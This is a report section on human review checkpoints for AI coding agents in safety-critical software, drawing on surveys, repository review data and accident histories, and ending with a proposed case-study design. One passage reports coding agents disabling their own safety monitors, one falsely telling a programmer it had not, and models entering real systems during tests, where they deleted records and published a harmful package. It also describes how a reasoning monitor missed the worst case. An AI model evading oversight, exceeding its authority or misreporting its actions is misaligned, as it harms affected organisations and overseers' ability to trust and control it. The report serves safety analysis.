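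Losing the ability to run the old model matters less if people review the code. The maker can archive the source code the agent wrote, along with the compiler, and rebuild the same program. The maker cannot rerun the model to investigate why it made a mistake, but companies have the same problem with programmers who leave. The loss is much more serious if the safety case relies on trust in the agent, because an assessor could not re-examine the agent later.

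Participants agreed that human review was essential for safety-critical software, but thought teams could reduce it for documentation, test generation and builds that never reach a product. One hoped that engineers might eventually trust agents as they trust compilers. Sun and Staron propose adjusting oversight to the type of artefact and the agent's proven reliability.

Test generation is a questionable entry on that list, because Charoosaei and colleagues found that AI-written tests can lock in a fault. "Documentation" is also risky if it includes requirements.

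The study reports quotations, many from the electronics company, but not how many participants held each view. The interviews took place before the 2026 models appeared, so participants' opinions of what agents can do may be out of date. The certification and archiving problems depend much less on how capable the agents are.

### Adoption, with and without permission

Black Duck (2025), which sells application security products, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 785 development and security professionals in embedded software in June 2025. It reports that 89.3 per cent of organisations used AI coding assistants and that 21.1 per cent were not confident they could stop AI from introducing security vulnerabilities.

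A quarter of the organisations prohibited the assistants, but most of these admitted that developers used them anyway. Black Duck's article on the survey gives the share as 75 per cent, while its lead researcher said "about 70%" in the accompanying interview. With either figure, about 18 per cent of all the organisations surveyed had developers using assistants despite a ban, and roughly 71 per cent used them with permission.

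Prohibited use of coding assistants weakens the evidence that a product is safe, even if human reviews continue. A car maker cannot classify a tool it does not know its engineers are using, and a reviewer who believes a colleague wrote the code has no reason to look for an agent's typical mistakes. But the survey does not show how many teams let agents work past a checkpoint, because a "coding assistant" may only complete lines as a programmer types.

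Answers may also depend on the respondent's role. In the same survey, 86 per cent of chief technology officers and directors considered their projects successful, compared with 56 per cent of hands-on developers.

RunSafe Security, another vendor, surveyed more than 200 people who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure in the US, the UK and Germany. According to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*, 80.5 per cent used AI tools and 83.5 per cent had put AI-generated code into production. Oddly, the second figure is higher, though some respondents may have counted code from suppliers or from tools they had since dropped. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that about half described their use as moderate and more than a quarter as extensive.

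Neither of two later surveys is a true successor. Black Duck's next survey found 97 per cent adoption, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck State of AI-Powered Software Development Report Released*, but it covered more than 800 enterprise software and operations engineers, not embedded teams specifically. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells debugging tools. That survey concluded that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

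All three companies sell remedies for the problems their surveys report, so there is reason to be cautious about their findings on risk. The adoption figures are more believable because separate surveys produced similar ones.

### How closely users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

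Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But the interruption rate does not measure how many problems users missed.

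Users may approve an agent's actions without much scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, so users could be right to approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested whether people were paying attention by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

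Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. That could explain the poor overall result, but it explains the decline less well, since they had just as little to lose at the start.

These requests also differ from checkpoints in a safety process because each is for permission to run one command, and a developer may see hundreds a day. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some may only have changed their minds, but the contrast suggests that people exercise more judgement when the questions are fewer and concern what to build. This modestly supports having people approve an agent's interpretation of the requirements before it writes code.

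Leaving coding details to the agent also carries a risk, because some of them are safety decisions, such as how the van's software handles a lost load signal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a user set off about five actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's.

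An agent can also stop and ask the human for clarification. In the Anthropic study of autonomy, Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the study did not establish whether it stopped to ask at the right moments. Claude models made many of the classifications in both studies, and what happened to the software afterwards was not observable in either.

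### Reviews in public repositories

On GitHub, a site that hosts code, a person or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and someone with authority over the project merges or rejects it. Public projects record who commented on each change and when. Researchers have used these records to measure how often agents' changes are merged without human review, and their results differ widely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 projects that had changes from both agents and people, and followed them until February 2026. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used projects with at least 500 stars. *On Autopilot?* (2026)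 included changes that people made with AI help.

| Source | Changes counted | No human review or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All agents' changes | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' changes in projects that also had people's changes | 70% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' changes merged in mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' changes merged in February 2026 | About 12% |
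| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | Agents' changes that a project merged or rejected | 11% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged changes that people made with AI help | 79% |

The figures vary partly because the studies cover different projects and months and define review differently. Developers can also read code without leaving a record, so a missing comment does not prove that nobody looked.

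The agents' figures are less alarming when compared with those for people's own changes. In projects with changes from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues' counts imply that 69 per cent of people's changes had no human review, almost the same as for agents. Agarwal and colleagues put the rate for people's merged changes at about 14 per cent, slightly above the latest figure for agents. *On Autopilot?* is the exception, because only 20 per cent of the merged changes that people wrote alone had no human comment.

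The larger difference is in who does the reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the average pattern across projects over the whole period.

| Human review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5 per cent of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48 per cent of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the figure for agents drops to 25.4 per cent, about half the figure for people. The second interpretation matches the safer reading of DO-178C's independence rule, under which the engineer and the agent together count as the developer.

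People also use comments differently when an agent wrote the change. In projects with changes by both agents and people, Duma and colleagues classified 26 per cent of human comments on agents' changes as instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6 per cent of those on people's changes. The remaining comments include brief approvals and thanks, so counting comments overstates how much evaluation took place.

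Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' test changes had no review, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Sun and Staron's participants likewise thought that test generation needs less human attention. In both cases, the danger is that weak tests could hide faults in the code.

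Agents' changes are also merged faster than people's. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, while the median for a person's change rose from about five hours to eight. These times include waiting, so they do not show how long anyone spent reading the changes.

Comment counts are no better as a measure of care, because more comments could mean closer reading or worse code. The findings also differ. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' changes, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's changes did.

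### Whether reviewers relax with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes over seven months, 11,429 reviews in all. They divided each person's reviews into ten consecutive stages. Between the first and last stages, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

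Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, they measured comments, not inspection, and a careful reviewer would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. The code may have improved, since all the agents received updates during 2025, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. Even in the last stage, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals.

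*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested a further prediction, that the wording of comments would show less effort before approvals rose. Approvals rose with experience, but the predicted change in wording did not appear. This weakens the case for habituation but does not rule it out.

Agarwal and colleagues found that more changes made by agents now receive review, and they present this as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result. Both findings could be true, because a project can review a larger share of its agents' changes while each regular reviewer gives them less attention.

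### Agents in build and release pipelines

Most software teams use automated pipelines to build, test and release their code, and an agent with control of a pipeline could remove a checkpoint. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority to act within one run of the pipeline, for example by writing a patch or repeating a test, from authority to change the pipeline itself, including its approval steps and the conditions for release.

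Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and products from companies including GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. None of these systems let an agent change approval steps or release rules without human approval. Agents typically proposed a patch, and a person decided whether to merge it. The researchers call this "bounded autonomy" and note that its safety comes from the surrounding controls, not from any guarantee about the agent.

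This was not a systematic review, and it relied partly on companies' public documentation, which Barnes and colleagues warn may be incomplete or influenced by marketing. Documentation also describes how a product is meant to work, which may differ from how people use it. A pipeline still has a human approval step even if the person who ran the agent is the only one who approves its patch, or approves it after only a glance.

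Barnes and colleagues also worry that agents could gain authority in small steps that each look reasonable. A van maker might first let an agent fix code that fails a braking test, and later let it adjust a test limit that seems too strict. The agent could then clear a failure by changing the limit instead of the code, and the person approving the release would still see that every test had passed.

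### Where accounts and records diverge

Sun and Staron's participants said that engineers must stay in control, but the public records include many changes that were examined only by the person running the agent, or by nobody. None of these records are known to come from the participants' companies, so they don't show that the participants misdescribed their own practice. The clearest contradiction between policy and practice within the same organisations is in Black Duck's survey, where most organisations that banned AI assistants admitted that their developers used them.

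The accounts and records of review workload are more consistent with each other. Most developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied commented less as they gained experience, and their median delay in getting to a change rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

None of these studies traced unreviewed changes to dangerous faults, so the harm from skipping review remains unknown. Suppose the van's maker merges 1,000 agent-written changes and 120 of them skip human review. The count in the records would be the same whatever those 120 changes contained. If all of them correct spelling in comments, review would have prevented no failures. If one in ten contains a fault and a reviewer would have found 60 per cent of the faults, skipping review lets through about seven faults that would have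 been caught.

It is also unclear how well ordinary software teams represent safety-critical ones. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with no duty to review anything, and a project with one maintainer has nobody else to review the code. A team working to ISO 26262 has to keep verification records and face an assessor, so it probably skips fewer reviews. But those records may not show how carefully a reviewer read the code. Even AUMOVIO's pilot did not log how often developers used each of its tools.

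## Accidents and incidents in which checks were missing or failed

Review records can show that nobody examined a change, but rarely whether the change hurt anyone. Accident investigators start from the harm and work back to the checks that should have prevented it. People wrote the software in the three accident histories below, so these cases are evidence about human checkpoints in general. The 2026 incidents involve AI agents that did things nobody had authorised.

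### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays, and installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, letters and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses.

X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, because a filter absorbs most of the beam before it reaches the patient. A turntable held the filter and the magnets that spread the weaker electron beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a strong beam could cause severe burns. The previous model had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this, but AECL relied mainly on software in the Therac-25.

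| Date | Hospital | What investigators established |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | A severe radiation burn; no specific fault identified |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | The hospital recorded "cause unknown" until a second overdose there |
| March and April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The software missed a quick correction by the operator, once in each month |
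| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A counter returned to zero, and the software skipped a safety check |

At Tyler, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software does not appear to have checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings. Both patients died from their overdoses.

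The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The software added one to a counter on every pass through a set-up routine, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The overdose happened because the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. A tester pressing the button at random would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering the fault.

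There was very little independent review before these accidents. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an older machine and leaving little documentation. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason. The US regulator, the FDA, required only a notice that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AECL later told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in that time, it would give 95 per cent confidence only that the mean time between failures was at least about 900 hours.

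A careful reader of the code might have spotted the counter fault long before a tester did. But in *Medical Devices*, a later account of the accidents, Leveson judges that standard testing and verification would most likely have missed the known faults because the design was so complex. AECL's experience after the accidents supports this. A consultant it hired to inspect the code found no faulty path in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not vouch for them with high confidence because the code was too complex and the time too short. AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

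A reviewer of the hazard analysis would have had an easier task, because they only had to notice that it left out software faults, even though the machine depended on software for safety. Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports adding a human checkpoint, though much earlier than code review.

AECL also delayed following good advice. After the Hamilton overdose, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it until after the second Yakima accident, in which the turntable was in the wrong position. Hospitals could keep treating patients while AECL considered the advice, so these reviews were not full checkpoints. The FDA's reviewers were more effective once the agency could approve or reject AECL's repairs. One noticed that test data meant to show a successful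 fix showed the opposite. AECL traced the discrepancy to a technician's mistake in filling in the form.

Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. They also had no detailed information about AECL's development process or the programmer's training, so their criticism of both is partly inference.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In Toyota cars with an electronic throttle, software reads the position of the accelerator pedal and controls how far the throttle opens. After many drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own, the US road safety agency asked NASA to help investigate. In February 2011, the US Department of Transportation announced that neither agency had found an electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. The causes they identified were pedals that stuck or became trapped.

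NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) has a separate 134-page appendix on the software. The report cautions that failing to prove an electronic cause does not clear the system, because no realistic amount of testing could rule one out.

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the backup protections might not respond. He also called Toyota's code reviews inadequate. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

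Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs, explains in a case study why such a fault would be dangerous. The controller had two processors, a main one and a monitor chip, each with its own software. A driver facing a wide-open throttle might pump the brakes, which uses up the brakes' power assistance. Holding the car then takes an average of about 175 pounds of force, so the driver may be unable to hold it if both processors fail.

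NASA and Barr disagreed less than the headlines suggested. NASA reported finding no evidence that electronics had caused the accelerations, while Barr argued that they could and probably had in this crash. A software task that stops may leave no trace, so neither could show directly what had happened inside the car. The verdict reflects what the jury found more likely than not, a lower standard than scientific proof.

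The throttle software could have had an assurance gap even if every reported acceleration came from a pedal rather than the software. An accident investigator needs evidence that a fault caused a crash, but a manufacturer writing a safety case has to give good grounds for believing that the fault will not cause one.

The cause of these crashes is still disputed, so nobody can say whether another human checkpoint would have prevented them. If Barr was right, a design reviewer might have asked what happens when each software task stops, and a test that stopped the tasks one at a time could have shown the result. ISO 26262 now highly recommends such fault-injection tests at ASIL D, but its first edition appeared only in November 2011. Reviewing the code of individual functions against their requirements would have been less likely to help, because each function could be correct while the protection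 around them was weak.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software function called MCAS had pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. The FAA (2021) named two safety issues in the design of MCAS. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and it could reset and repeat its command. One faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

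The fullest account of the approval process is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It describes how a later design change left the early reviews out of date. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The certification plans and some safety documents did not describe this extension, which made MCAS much more aggressive.

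The FAA also delegated much of the review. It initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, then passed them to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. JATR accepted that extensive delegation can be safe with adequate oversight, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the reviews.

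People did examine several of the assumptions behind MCAS, and some of those assumptions were poor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

before the pilots intervened. A crew that took eight seconds would face about 2.2 degrees. JATR found no research to support the four seconds, which came from guidance for test pilots who know what failure to expect. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer responses, even to events they expected.

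Boeing also relied on a questionable assumption to meet the reliability requirement for MCAS, which limited the probability of a hazardous failure to one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000. JATR observed that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

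JATR believes more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thinks FAA specialists would have demanded a special analysis if they had fully understood MCAS, and that this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. This is a strong argument for an independent checkpoint, but it assumes the reviewers would have received an accurate description of MCAS. The information was scattered across documents and went to separate groups within the FAA, so another sign-off on the same documents might have achieved little.

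Code review was also unlikely to help, because the main problems were in the requirements and design. A programmer could have confirmed that the code used one sensor and repeated its command as specified. Coding agents make this kind of failure more likely if they extend a function after people have approved its hazard analysis. In the van example, someone may have approved the pressure cap as a fixed value before the agent let it vary with load. That approval should expire when the function changes.

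JATR worked for only about five months, relied on preliminary accident reports, and could not see the content of Boeing's briefings to the FAA. Its members did not have to agree on every recommendation, and its statements about what more involvement would have achieved are expert judgements.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two coding agents had weakened their own monitoring systems during internal work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the first agent was fixing a testing system, with instructions not to send messages on the company's chat application, when it switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their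 own monitoring* (2026) also reports that both agents were carrying out assigned tasks.

Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, emphasises that the tasks were routine and that OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring turned off.

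This is a more direct warning for makers of safety-critical software than the older accidents are, because the agents weakened a check while changing code. Barnes and colleagues found no pipeline product that let agents change approval steps without a person's consent, but an agent may weaken a control that nobody meant it to be able to change. The false denial is a particular problem for anyone who approves a release based on the agent's summary. A person comparing the old and new versions, or an automatic check outside the agent's control, could have detected that the monitor was missing.

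The second disclosure is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

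The models had considerable evidence that the systems were real. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another concluded that it had reached a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, it usually continued. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single root cause, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem.

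Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Someone needed to confirm the isolation before the runs started. This is a check on the model gap between a test environment and the real world. Reviewing the work afterwards was less reliable, as one January incident came to light only in August, after an earlier search had missed it.

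Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that could block actions as they happened did so reliably. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed the most serious case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A person who reads an agent's explanation before looking at its code could make the same mistake.

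Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports a third case, in which a check worked. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model in July after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue.

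This arrangement brings in a person when something looks wrong, rather than at a fixed stage of development. It suits agents that work for hours, but it depends on the monitor detecting the problem. The van's agent broke no instruction when it left out the check for a lost load signal, so a monitor for forbidden actions would probably not have stopped it.

### Agent-written code in certified products

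None of these cases links an accident, a recall or a regulator's finding to agent-written code in a certified product. But the cases are too few, and several are too old, to be evidence that no such case exists.

Investigators might have trouble connecting an accident to code that an agent wrote. In a lawsuit over the Therac-25, AECL employees could give no information about the education or experience of the machine's only programmer. Investigators would have a similar problem if a company kept no log of which functions an agent wrote, and their report might correctly describe a missing branch without mentioning that an agent left it out. Few of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* reported keeping such logs.

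Many failures also go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the late 1980s, which found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The law did not require hospitals to report them until Congress changed it in 1990. The percentage therefore does not describe reporting today, but it shows that a lack of reports can be weak evidence that no failures occurred.

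Another reason for caution is that accidents can happen years after development begins. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the first crash came more than six years later. Agent-written code could also spend years in development before it controls an aircraft or a medical device, though cars that receive software updates could provide evidence much sooner.

### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

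Accident reports cover only products that failed, so they cannot show how often products with the same weakness worked safely. If investigators study ten accidents and find that eight involved software with no independent human review, how strongly this supports review depends on how many products skipped it overall. The two invented industries below each have 1,000 products and the same ten accidents.

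| | Products without review | Accidents without review | Products with review | Accidents with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most products skip review | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Few products skip review | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 2 (0.25%) |

The ten accident reports would be identical in both industries. In the first, review makes no difference to the accident rate. In the second, unreviewed products have 16 times the accident rate of reviewed ones, though this might be partly because careful makers also do other things better.

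Even when the total number of cases is known, an incident rate can be a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but many of those runs may never have presented the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated one scenario, the model involved in the original incident took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. That rate, however, gives little indication of how often such opportunities arise.

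Successful checks are also easy to overlook, because the injuries they prevent can go uncounted. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same editing fault that killed the two Tyler patients. Its hardware interlock stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. This happened at the University of Chicago whenever new students used the machine, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced the cause only after hearing about the Therac-25.

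The missing check also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. The JATR panel already knew that MCAS mattered when it began work. Before certification, a reviewer with limited time would have had to pick MCAS out from many other changes, including new engines, winglets and electronically controlled spoilers.

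## How case studies could test the claim of an unacceptable gap

A study planned in advance can count how many faults are introduced, how many each checkpoint catches and how many escape. Accident reports and review records lack these counts. Case studies suit this question because a checkpoint's value depends heavily on the people, deadlines and tools around it, and a laboratory experiment leaves out most of these.

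### What one case can establish

*Guidelines for conducting and reporting case study research in software engineering* (Runeson and Höst, 2009) describes a case study as an empirical investigation of a present-day phenomenon in its real setting. The case can be a project, a team or a single decision. The paper draws partly on the social scientist Robert Yin, who adds that the phenomenon may be hard to separate from its setting, and that researchers need several sources of evidence that converge. If a brake engineer says in an interview that they checked for signal loss, the researcher can compare this with the review tool's log, which may show that the file was open for 40 seconds.

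Software researchers use the term "case study" loosely. *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* (2024) found that only half of the papers it sampled were clearly case studies. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022) notes that, in principle, a researcher doing a case study takes no active part in what they are studying. A researcher who plants faults and changes the approval rules does take part, so the comparison of approval regimes proposed here is an experiment inside a case study.

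A single case can refute a universal claim. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan disproves the statement that all swans are white. Similarly, one well-documented project without an unacceptable gap would disprove the claim that autonomy beyond the checkpoints always leaves one. *The End of Code Review* makes the opposite claim, that human review "provides no genuine assurance". If a human reviewer caught one dangerous fault that every automated check missed, that would disprove this claim too, at least if it is taken literally. A van maker could not learn from either result what usually happens, and both sides would probably just weaken their claims.

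How much a result implies for other projects depends on the choice of case. Flyvbjerg argues that the cases where a claim is most likely to hold are especially suitable for refuting it, because a claim that fails there will probably fail elsewhere too. Someone trying to refute the claim of an unacceptable gap should therefore study software with severe hazards, shifting requirements and weak automated tests. Someone trying to support it should look for a gap in a small, fully specified function. But it's easy to misjudge a case. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg as a place where rational planning was unusually strong, and realised only halfway through that its business lobby was unusually strong too.

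A case study can also trace how a gap arises. In the van example, the researcher would follow the missing rule about a lost load signal from the first request to the release, recording who could have noticed the omission at each step and what information they had. That record could show whether the reviewer never saw the requirement or read it and trusted the agent's summary. The two problems need different remedies, and an escape rate can't distinguish between them.

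One case cannot show how common the gap is. Runeson and Höst write that a case study will never provide statistically significant conclusions, since it has far more variables than data points. Even if researchers picked a project at random and found a gap, the share of similar projects with a gap could be anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Planting hundreds of faults in that project would measure its own escape rate precisely, but not how much the rate varies between projects. Researchers also choose cases deliberately, which further weakens any extrapolation.

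### Three tests with thresholds fixed beforehand

Each reading of "unacceptable" needs its own measurement and a threshold set before anyone sees the results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that one leading method for assurance cases leaves practitioners to set thresholds by considering the system and its risks. For the van, the maker and an independent assessor could agree on the thresholds before the study. The numbers in this table are invented.

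| Reading | Measurement | Threshold | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | An assessor compares the project's records with a list of what ISO 26262 requires at ASIL D | No required item missing, and an accepted reason for every substituted method | The records meet the threshold without human approval at each stage |
| Excess risk | Dangerous faults reaching the vans per year | 0.5 | The upper end of the 95% interval is below 0.5 |
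| More escapes | Escape rate minus the rate under full review | 5 percentage points | The upper end of the 95% interval is below 5 points |

A regime that drops the independent confirmation and safety assessment that ISO 26262 requires at ASIL D is already known to fail the first test. The study should instead test whether an assessor would accept analysis and automated tests in place of human code inspection, keeping the required confirmation and assessment in every regime and varying only the other approvals.

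The excess-risk test needs more than an escape rate:

dangerous faults per year = changes × faults per change × escape rate × share that are dangerous.

In the earlier example, eight faults a year reached the vans at an escape rate of 4 per cent. If one in 20 is dangerous, that is 0.4 dangerous faults a year, which is below the limit. But if the 4 per cent comes from about 430 planted faults, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, or 0.6 dangerous faults a year, and the study would not show whether the limit is met. Researchers also choose how many faults to plant and how many of those are dangerous, so the number of faults per change and the dangerous share have to be measured from faults that occur naturally.

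In the more-escapes test, a study counts against the claim only if the whole interval lies below 5 points. If the whole interval lies above 5 points, the study supports the claim for that project, and if the interval includes 5 points, the result is inconclusive. Finding no significant difference between two regimes isn't enough to count against the claim, because a small study would often miss a real difference.

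### The brake controller under three regimes

The study would take real change requests for the brake-pressure controller, such as letting the cap rise with the van's load, and process each under the three regimes introduced earlier: human approval at every stage (full review), human approval only at release, and automated checks alone. The agent, its instructions and the automated checks would be the same in all three.

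Human review in the study should resemble engineers' normal practice, because using ideal reviewers would bias the comparison towards the checkpoints. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63 per cent of developers compared an agent's output with the requirements, 56 per cent inspected the changed lines and 21 per cent relied on another developer. A brake team would probably be stricter, so the researchers should observe its normal reviews and base the first regime's rules on them.

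The agent should draft each amended requirement once, and all three regimes should receive a copy of that draft. If the agent wrote a new draft for each regime, random variation in its output could be mistaken for an effect of the regime. Researchers then plant faults in four places and use a hidden test for each fault to check whether it remains at release.

| Place | Seeded fault | Hidden test |
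|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Delete the rule for a lost load signal | Cut the signal while the van is empty, load it, then demand an emergency stop |
| Code | Let the cap rise on an invalid signal if a trailer is attached | Attach a trailer and send an invalid signal |
| Tests | Change an expected result so that a cap that is too low passes | Run the tests on a version whose cap is too low |
| Environment assumptions | Tell the test rig that load readings are never over 10 milliseconds old, when the real sensor can take 500 | Replay signals recorded in a real van |

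A fault counts as escaped if its hidden test still detects it in the package that the regime would release. The assessors who run these tests should not know which regime produced the package, so someone else must first remove names, approvals and review comments. The regime cannot be hidden in the missing-evidence test, because the absence of signatures reveals it. A separate group should therefore judge the records, using a fixed checklist to limit the effect of their opinions about agents.

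Besides escapes and missing evidence, the researchers should record review hours and broken traceability links. A link is broken if it leads nowhere or to an outdated version, for example if the requirement for the cap has changed but its link still leads to a test of the old requirement. Recording review hours lets the researchers calculate how long it takes to catch each extra fault. If full review takes 800 hours more than release approval and catches 22 more faults, that is about 36 hours per extra fault. That time might be worth spending on faults that could disable the brakes, but not on misspelt comments.

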